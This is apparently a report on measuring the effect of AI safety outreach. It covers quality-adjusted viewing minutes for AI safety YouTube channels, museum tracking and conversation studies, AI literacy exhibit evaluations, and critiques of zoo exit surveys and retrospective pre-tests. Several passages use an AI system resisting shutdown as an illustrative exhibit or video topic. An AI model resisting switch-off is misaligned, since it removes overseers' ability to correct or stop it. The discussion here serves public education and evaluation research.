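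Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average world wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after weighting its mostly American audience by three. The wage and promotion figures have no quality weights, so they are not strictly comparable with the channels' scores.

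Miles's own channel shows how much the weights matter. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition. With an alignment of 1 and the audience weight of 12 that Abramovitch chose, the score is 379, above the range for good channels. With the same viewing time and cost but the audience weight of 4 that he gave to Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, Miles would have scored 126, below the range.

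Abramovitch chose a weight of 12 for Miles's audience after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. He asked most of them at a San Francisco venue and a regular social evening. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. Trazzi objected that Miles had for years been almost the only AI safety YouTuber. The survey also showed only that people near the AI safety movement in San Francisco had watched Miles, while the weight is supposed to describe all of his viewers, most of whom were not surveyed.

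Abramovitch explained that the weight roughly measures "the people we care most about reaching", and he would rather reach a poor computer science student than a mid-level property developer in Miami. That preference makes sense for recruiting researchers. But for teaching the public, the developer's understanding matters as much as the student's, so the weight would be close to 1 for everyone and Miles would score 31.6.

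### Corrections from the creators

The post drew 59 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. Several came from people whose channels were on the list. Trazzi wrote that Abramovitch had underestimated the minutes watched on Trazzi's TikTok channel about tenfold. He also wrote that Abramovitch had overstated the channel's cost at $24,000, when Trazzi had spent only four weeks on a grant that paid $2,000 a week. Correcting both figures raised Trazzi's score from 18 to 389.

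Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but defended the cost. He had counted everyone's unpaid time, because otherwise a creator could look efficient just by not drawing a salary. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and Abramovitch thought $26,000 would be fairer. Trazzi then counted 4.15 million minutes over the same 13 weeks, or 160 per dollar. He had first called the 18 and the 389 quality-adjusted, but he compared the 160 directly with the 18 and called both simply viewer minutes, so all three figures seem to leave out the quality weights.

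They also disagreed about the weights. Abramovitch had given the TikTok channel a combined weight of about 0.1, because it mostly reposted clips of other people's podcasts to an audience he rated low. Trazzi argued for 1, citing data showing that 61 per cent of his audience was over 35 and more than half lived in rich countries. He had first proposed a higher weight, but halved his fidelity score after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok took in much.

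| Channel and weights | Minutes per dollar | Combined weight | Weighted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, with Abramovitch's weights | 31.6 | 12 | 379 |
| Miles, with the audience weight for Rational Animations | 31.6 | 4 | 126 |
| Trazzi's TikTok, with Abramovitch's weights | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's TikTok, with Trazzi's weights | 160 | 1 | 160 |

On minutes alone, Trazzi's clips do five times as well as Miles's videos. With Abramovitch's weights, Miles's videos do more than twenty times as well as the clips. The clips lead again if Trazzi's view of his own audience is combined with the lower weight for Miles. Together, the ranges that Abramovitch considers normal for audience and fidelity allow one channel's minutes to count a million times as much as another's. When the researcher Michael Dickens ranked ten channels by views per dollar, the best did about 200 times as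 well as the worst, so people can disagree about the weights by far more than the counts differ.

Miles reported 46.4 million minutes watched on his channel, about 50% more than Abramovitch's estimate. His many appearances on Computerphile, a popular channel about computer science, added an estimated 97 million. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. These figures give 479 minutes per dollar before any weighting, instead of 31.6. That is too high because it leaves out the value of his unpaid work and whatever Computerphile spent, but the right figure is hard to determine.

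For the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the list combined a cost of $500,000 with the 17 million views of the nonprofit's whole channel. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast itself. About 12 million of the others came from three short films about killer robots and nuclear war. Trazzi also thought 33 per cent was far too high an estimate of how much of a podcast viewers watch, since viewers of his most popular ones watched about 12 per cent. For a two-hour episode, 33 per cent is about 40 minutes and 12 per cent is about 14 minutes.

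Chen replied that the two of them had only about a quarter of a full-time job's hours for the project, so they preferred to publish early and let people correct them. He thought it was good to have "some made-up numbers" and expected people to disagree about quality. Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and put in their own weights, and said nobody should move large amounts of money because of it. This openness is the best thing about the exercise, because the creators could see which numbers to dispute. But if readers can choose their own weights, the final score depends on who is using the spreadsheet.

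A rater's existing opinion of a channel could also affect the weights. Earlier in 2025, on the page where Trazzi was raising money for the TikTok channel, Abramovitch had questioned whether posting clips deserved a six-figure salary and said he was going to start a project on cost-effectiveness. He later told Trazzi that he had planned the project before the funding request appeared and hadn't adjusted the weights to make Trazzi look bad, and there is no sign that he did. Still, a funder who wanted trustworthy weights would get them from several people who hadn't taken a public position on any of the channels, without telling them what each channel had cost.

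### Whether minutes are the right thing to count

Adding up minutes treats the hundredth minute a person watches as equal to the first. Dickens thought this was badly wrong and suggested that value might grow with the logarithm of the time watched, so that going from one minute to ten would be worth as much as going from ten to a hundred. That would favour short videos seen by many people. Abramovitch answered that long videos do much more to make people act, and asked readers when they had last done anything because of a video less than a minute long. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, and thought the value per minute fell only slightly as a person watched longer.

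Both of them were guessing, and the answer must depend on what the minutes contain. In the invented video about an AI system that resists being switched off, the explanation began at minute 12. Someone who left at minute 11 would add 11 minutes to the total without hearing any of the explanation. The member of the AI in Context team said in the forum discussion that some stories take 20 minutes to tell and others 45, and that part of a video's value depends on whether people remember what it was about.

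Trazzi went further and argued that minutes are the wrong proxy if the goal is action. Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, made a video asking viewers to email their political representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations led to fewer emails. Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with the number of successful calls to action per view. Emails are certainly closer to an effect on the world, and a campaign should count them. But the video's selling point was that sending one took 17 seconds, and someone can do that without being able to say what the danger is. Trazzi also thought his measure might be short-sighted, since a video may be only the first step in a change that takes years.

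Trazzi later reported that his documentary, which cost about $13,500, had received 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is under 12 minutes per dollar, barely more than Abramovitch's estimate for paying strangers to watch. Trazzi thought the main result was that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said a couple of weeks after the release that he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Trazzi had received many comments from friends at the company, and assumed that people there had watched the film and that this had put pressure on Hassabis. If Trazzi is right, 12 minutes per dollar greatly understates what the film achieved. The counts can't settle whether he is, and comments from friends are weak evidence that Hassabis even saw the film.

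Another commenter, Lucia, wrote that the calculation measured video consumption when what mattered was change in the world, and sketched a logic model that ran from views to knowledge to behaviour. Someone else compared QAVM to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. But randomised trials have shown how well bed nets work, so a charity can estimate the cases prevented from the number of nets it hands out. Nobody has a similar figure for how many minutes of video it takes to teach one person one idea.

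Martin Percy, a filmmaker who makes interactive training videos, objected most directly that YouTube has no data on learning. He argued that it is an advertising medium, and that advertisers don't mind whether anyone understands a video as long as people see the advertisement. He thought an honest title for the comparison would have been a question about the cost per view. Spartz had proposed using advertising rates as an objective measure of a creator's influence. Those rates reflect what viewers might buy, so his proposal rather supports Percy's point.

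Percy wanted makers to build questions into the videos. Participants in his AI workshop say at the start and end how important they think the AI revolution is. The share who consider it as important as the evolution of humans rises from about 10 per cent to about 40. Percy described this as a change in understanding, but the answers show only a shift in belief. The format would work just as well with a question about why a system might resist being switched off.

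Abramovitch conceded that viewer minutes were an imperfect proxy for engagement and that later analyses should go deeper. His formula includes a fidelity weight for how well the audience receives the message, which he judged by watching the videos himself rather than by measuring what viewers understood.

### A plan to replace the guesses

Aditya Mehta, an economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed on Manifund in 2025 to ask viewers what they had learned from AI safety videos. Mehta requested $14,800, about a tenth of the cost of each of AI in Context's first two videos. Of this, $11,000 would pay for eight 90-minute watch parties. At each party, ten people would receive $40 an hour to watch AI safety videos while the organisers recorded what they understood and whether they wanted to know more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments from about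 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection, and four experts would check the scoring rules. Mehta hoped to link the scores to figures such as click-through rates and repeat views, so that funders could estimate a video's effect on understanding from its YouTube data.

The first half of this plan was better than the second, because even a few dozen viewers explaining a video in their own words would improve on one evaluator's impression of it. But if each party watched a different video, only ten people would have seen each one. If six of the ten understood it, the true share among similar viewers could easily be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. Eight videos would also be far too few to show whether click-through rates predict understanding, and the viewers would be paid, unlike the audience at home. Showing one or two videos to all 80 people would have been more useful, though it would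 have answered a narrower question.

Abramovitch gave the project $5,000, and Percy contributed $50 through Manifund. Two other donations brought the total to $6,060, about two fifths of what Mehta had asked for. The Manifund account shows a $6,000 withdrawal in early 2026. Mehta had moved into AI governance research by then and does not appear to have published any results from the watch parties.

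## Observing what visitors do and say at exhibits

Unlike the makers of a video, a museum's staff have their audience in the building, where they can watch and listen.

### Timing and tracking

An observer waits near the entrance to an exhibition with a floor plan and a stopwatch. The observer chooses visitors by a fixed rule, such as taking the next adult to cross a certain line, to avoid picking people who look interested. The observer follows each visitor at a distance, marking every stop on the plan and how long it lasts. A stop usually means standing still and looking at something for at least two or three seconds. When the visitor leaves, the observer records the total time, the number of stops, the visitor's approximate age and the size of the group.

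Many observers also use codes to record behaviour. Those in *Seeing tracking and timing* (2019) noted when a visitor called someone over to look, and timed how long people watched a 10-minute video. *Visitor Observation*, a guide from the Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology in Cambridge, explains how to combine many tracking sheets into a heat map of a gallery. The museum does not ask visitors for permission first, because it wants to see how they naturally behave. Following people without telling them makes some evaluators uncomfortable, as the title of Kera Collective's *A Quiet Unease About Timing and Tracking Observations in Museums* suggests.

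Beverly Serrell, a museum consultant in Chicago, used two measures that allow for differences in exhibition size to make the results of tracking studies comparable. She gathered studies of 110 exhibitions for a 1998 book, and *Paying More Attention to Paying Attention* (Serrell, 2010) added 50 more. The average visit to an exhibition lasted about 20 minutes.

The sweep rate is the floor area in square feet divided by the average visit length in minutes. A low sweep rate means people moved through the space slowly. Diligent visitors are those who stop at more than half of the exhibition's elements, such as displays, panels and videos. Serrell reports them as a percentage of all tracked visitors.

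Across the 50 exhibitions, the average sweep rate was 300 square feet per minute, and 26 per cent of visitors were diligent. Only seven exhibitions had both a sweep rate below 300 and more than 51 per cent diligent visitors. These seven had relatively few elements, and Serrell concluded that cutting elements would often make an exhibition better used and perhaps cheaper. The figures came from studies that Serrell could find or that colleagues would share, so they may not represent museums in general. In a later article, Serrell combined 65 newer studies with the original 110 and used nearly the same benchmarks, a sweep rate of 300 and 25 per cent diligent visitors.

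Suppose a museum opens a 2,400-square-foot exhibition on AI risk with 12 elements. Observers track 50 visitors, who stay for an average of 10 minutes, and 18 of them stop at seven or more elements. The sweep rate is 2,400 ÷ 10, or 240 square feet per minute, and 36 per cent of visitors are diligent. Both figures are better than Serrell's averages.

The most popular element is a game in which one visitor at a time tries to switch off a simulated robot. If visitors spend an average of three of their 10 minutes queueing for it, they spend only seven minutes on the exhibition itself, and the sweep rate without the queue is 343, which is worse than average. If the museum installed a second copy of the game and visitors left three minutes sooner, having seen and done the same things, the official sweep rate would rise from 240 to 343, making the exhibition appear worse even though the change had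 improved it.

The percentage of diligent visitors depends on what the museum counts as an element. If the observers counted 12 elements but left out four wall panels that nobody stopped at, the true number would be 16, and a visitor who stopped at seven would no longer be diligent. Comparing an exhibition before and after a change is therefore safer than comparing it with another museum's, as long as the observers follow the same rules both times.

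### What a long stay means

Serrell calls paying attention "a prerequisite for learning" and cites a 1998 study of families by Borun and colleagues that linked longer visits to more learning. People also tend to remember the exhibits where visitors spend more time. When visitors leaving *Revealing Bodies*, an exhibition at the Exploratorium, described it in their own words, they mostly mentioned exhibits where many people had stopped.

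Some of this link may come from the visitors themselves. The slowest sweep rate in Serrell's collection was for an exhibition about Kachemak Bay, at a museum in Homer, Alaska. Homer is at the end of the road, so people have to make an effort to get there, and the museum's audience is highly educated. These visitors would probably stay longer and answer more questions correctly than a casual crowd at almost any exhibition. At a ticketed *Star Wars* exhibition, visitors stayed for an average of 58 minutes, and Serrell notes that people who have paid usually want their money's worth.

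In other exhibitions, visitors stayed because they could sit and watch a video or because they were waiting their turn. At *Moneyville*, a queue contributed to a slow sweep rate. Most visitors to exhibitions like these still stopped at less than a quarter of the elements. Timing alone cannot distinguish a visitor who is absorbed from one who cannot find the start button.

Short visits are also hard to interpret. Some visitors literally ran through *Furniture City*, a large exhibition at the Grand Rapids Public Museum. Its sweep rate was 800, and only 4 per cent of its visitors were diligent. Yet visitors' answers to exit questionnaires showed that they understood its main ideas. They may have picked these up quickly or known them already.

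Tracking gives the clearest evidence about what visitors missed. If only 12 per cent of visitors stop at the display that explains why an AI system might resist being switched off, at most 12 per cent can have learned the explanation from it. In *Invention at Play*, 26 of the 83 exhibits each attracted less than 5 per cent of the audience. Serrell also found that about 30 per cent of visitors typically stop at a video, and fewer stay to the end, so if a museum puts its main argument in a film, most visitors will miss it.

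An evaluation of *Amazing Feats of Aging*, an exhibition at the Oregon Museum of Science and Industry, combined tracking with interviews and questionnaires. It concluded that the exhibition could teach adults and children a good deal, but the tracking showed that few casual visitors stayed long enough or paid close enough attention to learn that much. Interviews alone would have made the exhibition look much more successful.

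### Recording what visitors say

Conversation can show what people are doing during a long stop. At the entrance to *Frogs*, another Exploratorium exhibition, a large tank seemed empty because the toads in it were nocturnal and hard to spot. An observer with a stopwatch would have seen people staring at plants, apparently confused. In recordings by Sue Allen, a researcher at the museum, one visitor wondered whether the animals had buried themselves, and another suggested camouflage and noted that the water was moving. The tank drew more complex reasoning than any other exhibit.

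Allen recorded visitors who came in pairs and sorted their talk into five categories, which the National Research Council later summarised:

- Perceptual talk identifies or describes something, or quotes a label. "Oh, it's a Golden Frog" is an example.
- Conceptual talk interprets what visitors see. One visitor inferred "They eat mice" from a jar of frog food. It also includes guesses about causes, and remarks about one's own knowledge, such as surprise that frogs catch food with their tongues.
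- Connecting talk links an exhibit to a memory, to something the visitor already knows or to another exhibit.
- Strategic talk is about how to use an exhibit, or how well someone did at it.
- Affective talk expresses pleasure, disgust or fascination.

In Allen's research, visitors engaged in perceptual talk at 70 per cent of the types of exhibit and conceptual talk at 56 per cent. These are percentages of exhibit types, so they don't mean that visitors spent more than half of their conversation reasoning. About 40 per cent of visitors' responses were emotional. Tenenbaum, citing the same research, reports that 83 per cent of what visitors said was about the exhibits.

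The categories also don't record whether a remark is correct. Suppose a visitor playing the game with the simulated robot says, "It won't let me turn it off because it's scared of dying." An evaluator would code this as conceptual talk, since it explains what the robot did. But if the exhibit was meant to show that a system can't finish its task once it is off, the visitor has misunderstood it. Evaluators of an AI risk exhibition should mark each explanation for accuracy as well as type, and count the mistaken ones so designers know what to fix.

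Conversation also varies with the exhibit and the visitors. In *Discussing the role of conversation*, Hohenstein reports that live animals prompt some talk about ideas, while talk at hands-on exhibits is mostly about how to work them. Hohenstein also warns that conversation patterns differ between cultures, so a quiet family may be learning as much as a noisy one. Most AI exhibits are hands-on, so their designers should expect much of the talk to be about how to work them.

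Recordings of visitors' conversations can reveal behaviour that observers miss. Tenenbaum describes research in a natural history museum in which observers saw slightly more than half of visitors read or glance at the labels, but recorded conversations showed that more than 70 per cent used the text when they spoke. However, museums are noisy, transcripts take a long time to make, and someone has to interpret each remark. Allen called the method "fertile but costly". It therefore suits a small sample of visitors, alongside less laborious methods for everyone else.

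More talk doesn't always mean more of the learning a museum wants. In *Conversation and Object Manipulation Influence Children's Learning in a Museum*, Jant, Haden and colleagues (2014) gave cards with discussion questions to a randomly chosen subset of 78 families, and those families talked in more depth at the first exhibit. In an earlier study of a building exhibit, Benjamin, Haden and Wilkerson (2010) coached some families to ask questions and others to brace their structures with triangles. Parents coached only in conversation asked more questions than those coached only in building, but their families used fewer triangles. Evaluators would have disagreed about which coaching worked better depending on whether they counted questions or looked at the structures.

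### Evaluations of exhibits about AI

During the pandemic, Duri Long, Brian Magerko and colleagues designed boxes of activities that taught families about AI at home. Long (2023) describes the team's plans to turn some of them into museum exhibits. The fullest published evaluation of the resulting exhibits is *Designing and Evaluating Museum Exhibit Prototypes to Foster Middle Schoolers' AI Literacy* (Darabipourshiraz, Rollins and colleagues, 2026), which Long and Magerko co-authored. The team installed three prototypes in a large science museum in the American Midwest for two days, filmed people using them and interviewed 29 children aged 10 to 14.

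At the first exhibit, DataBites, children made pizzas and sandwiches from physical pieces, and a computer learned to tell the two foods apart from pictures of what they had made. At Knowledge Net, children gave facts to a cartoon character, which then looked and behaved accordingly. LuminAIx was a projected dance partner that copied and varied the children's moves. The researchers scored the children's answers from 0 to 3, where 1 was a partial answer and 2 an adequate one.

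| Exhibit | Idea | Children who showed they understood it |
|---|---|---|
| DataBites | The examples affect what the AI learns | 17 of 24 |
| DataBites | The AI learns from patterns in the examples | 4 of 24 |
| Knowledge Net | False information going in produces false results | 14 of 22 |
| LuminAIx | The AI responds to the visitor's movements | 16 of 18 |
| LuminAIx | It uses those movements to choose its own | 9 of 18 |

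DataBites did well on the usual measures of attention. The 56 people who used it stayed for an average of 3.61 minutes, above the 3.3 minutes that researchers associate with prolonged, active engagement, and 22 of the 24 children interviewed enjoyed it. But the children's average scores on its five questions ranged from 0.71 to 1.46, so the typical answer was not adequate on any question. Children who had made food that meant something to them, such as a burger like one they ate with their parents, did no better on the related questions than other children.

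Within the exhibit, however, attention and learning were related. Visitors spent more than three minutes making their pizzas and sandwiches and less than 50 seconds watching the computer sort new pictures. When the researchers asked how to teach a computer to recognise the two foods, 14 children named at least one step, mostly preparing the examples, and only three also named training and testing. The children may have remembered the first step because it took longer or because it was hands-on. The team recommends making the testing step equally hands-on, which might help where just making it longer might not.

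Video also showed a misunderstanding that a quiz could easily have missed. One child stacked the parts of a sandwich as if about to eat it, but the computer's camera was overhead, so its image showed only a single slice of bread. This tells designers that children may not realise how different the computer's view is from theirs.

Knowledge Net shows the danger of relying only on what visitors say at exhibits. In the videos, no child predicted aloud how a character would change when given a new fact, but in interviews, 14 of 22 said that an AI given false information would reproduce it. These children may have reasoned silently at the exhibits, or they may have already known the answer, a possibility that Darabipourshiraz and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers did not test children beforehand because it would have interrupted the visit. Parents said that 17 of the 29 children already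 had some or a lot of knowledge of AI, so the study can't show how much of what the children knew came from the exhibits.

The webinar slides *Creativity and Embodiment in the Design of Interactive Installations for AI Literacy* (Magerko, Long and Roberts, 2026) list interviews, a knowledge test after the visit, and analysis of visitors' conversations and of the things they make. Combining these four methods is better than using any one alone, though the combination lacks a test before the visit.

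Greenwald, Cavero and colleagues at the Lawrence Hall of Science in Berkeley relied more on close observation. In *Building Blocks for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, they followed seven groups through an exhibit in which an animated character reads visitors' facial expressions, then walked some visitors back through it to ask about their experience. One boy tried to teach the system to tell his silly faces from his serious ones. When it did badly, he paused, then tested whether it could tell if he was wearing glasses. The failure led him to experiment, but on a timing sheet this would look like a long stop at an exhibit that didn't work properly.

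A five-year-old at the same exhibit explained that the system had called her face serious because her mouth was silly but her eyes weren't, which her mother had suggested a little earlier. Greenwald and colleagues believe that the girl would not have come up with the explanation alone but did understand that the system looked at different parts of her face. Researchers can use a transcript to credit the idea to the family, but they would have to ask the girl about another face to find out how much of it was hers. Greenwald and colleagues also thought that visitors stayed longer because large screens showed them their own faces, which people can enjoy without learning anything about AI.

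The museum's team collected a larger set of recordings, about 20 hours of audio, at the Exploratorium's "Adventures in AI". Gupta, who analysed them, reports that 17 groups (52 people) wore microphones for visits of 20 to 80 minutes. Even the shortest visit was as long as Serrell's average, but people who agree to wear a microphone may look around more thoroughly than casual visitors. Gupta also observed another 28 groups over three days.

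Gupta sorts visitors' behaviour into "hanging out", "messing around" and "geeking out". At *This or That*, an exhibit where an AI placed visitors' photographs along a scale, some people took pictures and laughed. Others compared where their pictures landed, and a few formed theories about what the AI was detecting and tested them. A log of past results helped because visitors could look for patterns in it. These findings are preliminary and do not show how many people reached the "geeking out" stage or whether their theories were right. Both would be worth publishing once the coding is complete.

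Carnegie Mellon University's *Adding AI to Museum Exhibits Increases Learning, Keeps Kids Engaged Longer* reports that time spent and learning rose together at an exhibit that uses AI to teach a subject other than AI. The exhibit gives children computer-based challenges to work through by hand, so those who stay longer have more chances to practise. Time spent is likely to be a better guide to learning at an exhibit like this than at one where visitors can stay for ten minutes without having to think.

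### Exhibits about AI risk

None of these evaluations deals with catastrophic risk. The three prototypes taught how AI systems learn and use information. "Adventures in AI" covered some harms, but Axios mentions bias and environmental damage, not loss of control. No one appears to have published an evaluation of an exhibit specifically about AI risk.

The Misalignment Museum, a small temporary show that opened in San Francisco in 2023, was the obvious candidate for evaluation. Its curator, Audrey Kim, told Euronews (2023) that the show imagined a world in which AI had destroyed most of humanity, regretted it and built a memorial. According to Blooloop, the museum wanted to increase knowledge of artificial general intelligence and build support for reducing its risks. An evaluator could have checked whether it increased knowledge by asking visitors, on their way in and out, how such a system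 might come to do harm.

Tracking where visitors stopped would have been a poor substitute for listening to them. In the first display, an AI commented on visitors who crossed its line of sight, and many people will stop to hear what a machine says about them, whether or not they learn anything about AI risk. Their conversations might have revealed more, particularly about how they understood the show's central joke. A visitor could have left believing that the danger is an AI that turns against people and might later feel sorry, rather than one that pursues a goal nobody intended.

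## Asking people what they think they learned

An evaluator who has no time to follow visitors or transcribe their conversations can ask them at the exit what they learned. Spooner, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Zoos and Aquariums in the Public Mind*, cite research by Roe and colleagues showing that zoos around the world mostly judge their teaching by how much visitors say they learned, how satisfied they were and how many people took part.

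Exit surveys are popular partly because they are quick and easy to run. In *Visitor Evaluation Toolbox*, Falk, Bronnenkant and colleagues (2007) gave American zoos a one-page form that takes a visitor about five minutes. Staff could collect the 200 completed forms a zoo needed in a week or less, and the manual included software to summarise the answers. Falk and colleagues also promised zoos "hard data" to show their donors.

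The answers are also nearly always favourable. People who have spent an afternoon and paid for a ticket don't like to say that they learned nothing, and many want to please the interviewer. Bored visitors may be missing from the survey because they went home early or refused to take part.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a self-report measures what people believe about their skill, not the skill itself. The belief may be correct, but people can't easily check it. A visitor who left the Misalignment Museum thinking that the main danger is an AI that hates people could sincerely tick "I learned a lot about AI risk."

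### The zoo study

Zoo researchers have argued about this method in unusual detail. The dispute began with a three-year study for the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits American zoos. *Why Zoos & Aquariums Matter* (Falk, Reinhard and colleagues, 2007) reported that more than 5,500 visitors at 12 institutions took part. The National Science Foundation funded the study with a grant that Spooner and colleagues put at over $1 million.

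About 3,000 of those visitors only helped develop a questionnaire about why people go to zoos. The phase that measured the effects of a visit took place in the summer of 2005 and included 1,862 adults at two zoos and two aquariums. They answered ten multiple-choice questions about biodiversity, habitats and ecosystems when they arrived, and the same questions in a different order when they left.

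As they left, visitors also rated 13 statements from 1 to 7, including "There is a lot I can do to conserve" and "Animals are amazing". The form had two columns, one for how they felt now and one for how they had felt before the visit. They had not rated the statements on arrival, so the "before" ratings came from memory.

The two measures gave very different results. Scores on the ten questions did not change significantly overall, although about a tenth of visitors improved. On the 13 statements, Falk and colleagues reported an increase of 61 per cent for "There is a lot I can do to conserve" and 54 per cent for "I am part of the solutions to nature's problems". What these are percentages of is unclear, because the report also gives 54 per cent as the share of people who commented on their own role in conservation, and as the share whom the visit prompted to reconsider that role.

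The association's president, Jim Maddy, said that for the first time zoos had reliable data on their positive impact. Many zoos and aquariums publicised the study on their websites.

### The critics and the reply

In *Do Zoos and Aquariums Promote Attitude Change in Visitors?* (2010), Marino, Lilienfeld and colleagues listed seven threats to the study's validity, called its main conclusions unfounded, and urged zoos to stop citing it. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

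Marino and colleagues were wrong in one of their criticisms, that the researchers had used no direct measures of knowledge. The ten multiple-choice questions measured it directly, and later in the same article they quote the finding from those questions that there was no overall change in understanding. That finding weakens the zoos' claims more than the lack of a test would have.

Marino and colleagues' objection about demand characteristics, the cues that let respondents work out which answer the researcher hopes for, is much better. Zoos surround their visitors with messages about conservation. Marino and colleagues also quote the manual, which tells staff to explain the purpose of the study and to assure visitors that taking part will benefit others. Staff might give that assurance only when thanking people at the end, but the manual also tells them to "always explain" that the aim is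 to make the institution even better, which is a stronger hint. The manual was for zoos that wanted to repeat the survey, so it is indirect evidence of what the original interviewers said. Whatever they said, the form put "before visit" and "now" side by side, and most people can guess which number is supposed to be higher. A visitor who wants to please the zoo can easily circle a 7, but can't answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing or guessing the answer.

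Marino and colleagues also object that 11 of the 13 statements were worded positively, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. But this tendency would raise the "before" ratings as well as the "now" ratings, so much of its effect would cancel out. The greater problem is that a tired visitor could circle a slightly higher number all the way down the second column, and the researchers would be unlikely to notice. One of the two negative statements, "I am part of the problems with nature", is also ambiguous. The zoos wanted visitors to learn that people damage ecosystems, so someone who agreed with it more after the visit may have understood the message.

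The study did not control for novelty. An exciting day out can put people in a good mood, and visitors might also have rated many of the statements more highly after a day at an amusement park. Without such a comparison, the researchers could not attribute the higher ratings to the animals or the teaching. This would not matter to a zoo that only wanted to know whether people left feeling different. But the zoo would still need to know whether the feeling lasted, and the researchers interviewed only a small fraction of the visitors again months later.

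Sampling was a smaller weakness. Interviewers sensibly approached whichever group came next and logged refusals. But the researchers published nothing from the log, so readers cannot tell whether keen visitors were more likely to agree to an interview. They also did not report how many people's attitudes had worsened, though the form would have recorded it.

Falk, Heimlich and colleagues replied in *Critique of a Critique* (2010) that their critics had seriously misrepresented the study's purpose and methods. They said the methods followed accepted practice and the conclusions agreed with a growing body of research. According to Spooner and colleagues, Falk's team also said the study was meant to be descriptive. Marino and colleagues answered in *Strong claims, feeble evidence* (2011) that the original report had made strong causal claims. In their first article, they had counted nine such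 claims.

The critics are right about causation. The 2007 report states that visits have a "measurable impact" on attitudes and understanding, which goes well beyond description. The appeal to accepted practice is also weak. Spooner and colleagues point out that many of the other zoo studies used similar methods, so those studies may agree because they share the same faults. But the researchers had a fair complaint about the knowledge test, and their critics went too far in calling the primary findings uninterpretable.

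The flat test score is the easiest result to interpret, because the same people answered the same questions twice. It doesn't show that visitors learned nothing, since many already knew the basic ecology and the questions did not cover particular animals or exhibits. Falk and colleagues thought they would "very likely" have found gains if they had asked about those. They may be right, but they did not test this, and the association still announced an impact on understanding.

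### Remembering what one used to think

The "before visit" column is a retrospective pre-test, in which people say afterwards what they knew or thought beforehand. Falk and colleagues chose this method because visitors tend to overstate their attitudes on arrival, which leaves little room for a rating to go up. The method also avoids response shift, a change in the standard by which people judge themselves. People who learn more about a subject often discover how little they knew, and rate themselves lower than they would have before.

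Suppose Ruth goes to a talk about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Beforehand, she rates her understanding at 5 out of 7, because she has seen it happen in films. The talk explains that a system cannot finish its task once it is off, which had never occurred to her. Afterwards she rates herself at 5 again, since she now realises how much there is to know. Looking back, she thinks her first rating should have been 2. Her ratings from before and after the talk show no change, while the retrospective pre-test shows a gain of 3 points and is closer to the truth.

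Now suppose the talk was muddled and taught her nothing. She still rates herself at 5 on arrival and 5 on leaving. But she has paid a babysitter and spent an hour at the talk, and she doesn't want to think it was for nothing. When the form asks how well she understood the subject before the talk, she decides it must have been about a 3.

| | Clear talk | Muddled talk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating on arrival | 5 | 5 |
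| Self-rating on leaving | 5 | 5 |
| Earlier understanding, as she remembers it on leaving | 2 | 3 |
| Change from the rating on arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Change from the remembered rating | +3 | +2 |
| Score on a four-question test, before and after | 1, then 3 | 1, then 1 |

The ordinary comparison doesn't show what Ruth learned from the clear talk, and the retrospective one wrongly shows learning from the muddled talk. In this example, only the test distinguishes between the two talks.

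Research supports both halves of the example. Marino and colleagues cite a review by Colosi and Dunifon, who found that ordinary before-and-after ratings tend to underestimate a programme's effect and retrospective ones tend to overestimate it. They also cite work by Conway and Ross on people who expected a programme to improve them. When it didn't, these people often remembered their starting point as worse than it was.

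Falk and colleagues argued that the retrospective method was more reliable, citing two earlier studies. Marino and colleagues checked both studies and found that neither gave a figure for reliability. Even a reliable form can produce wrong results, because reliability only means that people answer consistently, and visitors may consistently flatter a zoo.

The method makes most sense for people who have learned enough to see their earlier mistakes, as Ruth might if she discovers that she never understood an argument. Marino and colleagues think it suits training over a fairly long period, so it might suit a course on AI safety that lasts several weeks. It is less suited to measuring attitudes, because a zoo visitor is unlikely to discover that she had misjudged how amazing she found animals.

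Most people also know how worried they are about AI when they arrive at a talk, so an evaluator gains little by asking them to recall it later. Wilson asked people how much a short reading had changed their concern. That question is open to the same errors as the "before visit" column, because respondents have to remember their earlier concern and can probably guess which answer the researcher would like.

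### Self-rated and tested knowledge of AI

The zoo studies do not show how closely people's ratings of their own knowledge match what they know. Researchers on AI literacy have compared the two directly. A 2024 review by Lintner found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, but only three tested people instead of relying on self-ratings.

Researchers usually compare self-ratings with test scores by calculating a correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's ratings predicted their scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that the ratings didn't help predict scores at all. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies of German-speaking adults. The first was by Koch and colleagues, and the other two were by Markus and colleagues, beginning with *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025). *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers and trainee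 teachers in Taiwan.

| Study | Participants | Correlation of self-ratings with test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | 120 | 0.21 |
| Markus and colleagues, 2025 | 514 | 0.04 |
| Markus and colleagues, 2026 | 2,131 | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 288 | 0.07 to 0.24 |

Verí's combined figure for the first three is 0.055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so the true value could be zero. All three came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating scale. The largest study has a p-value that doesn't fit its correlation and sample size. Leaving that study out makes little difference, because the other two average about 0.07 when weighted by size.

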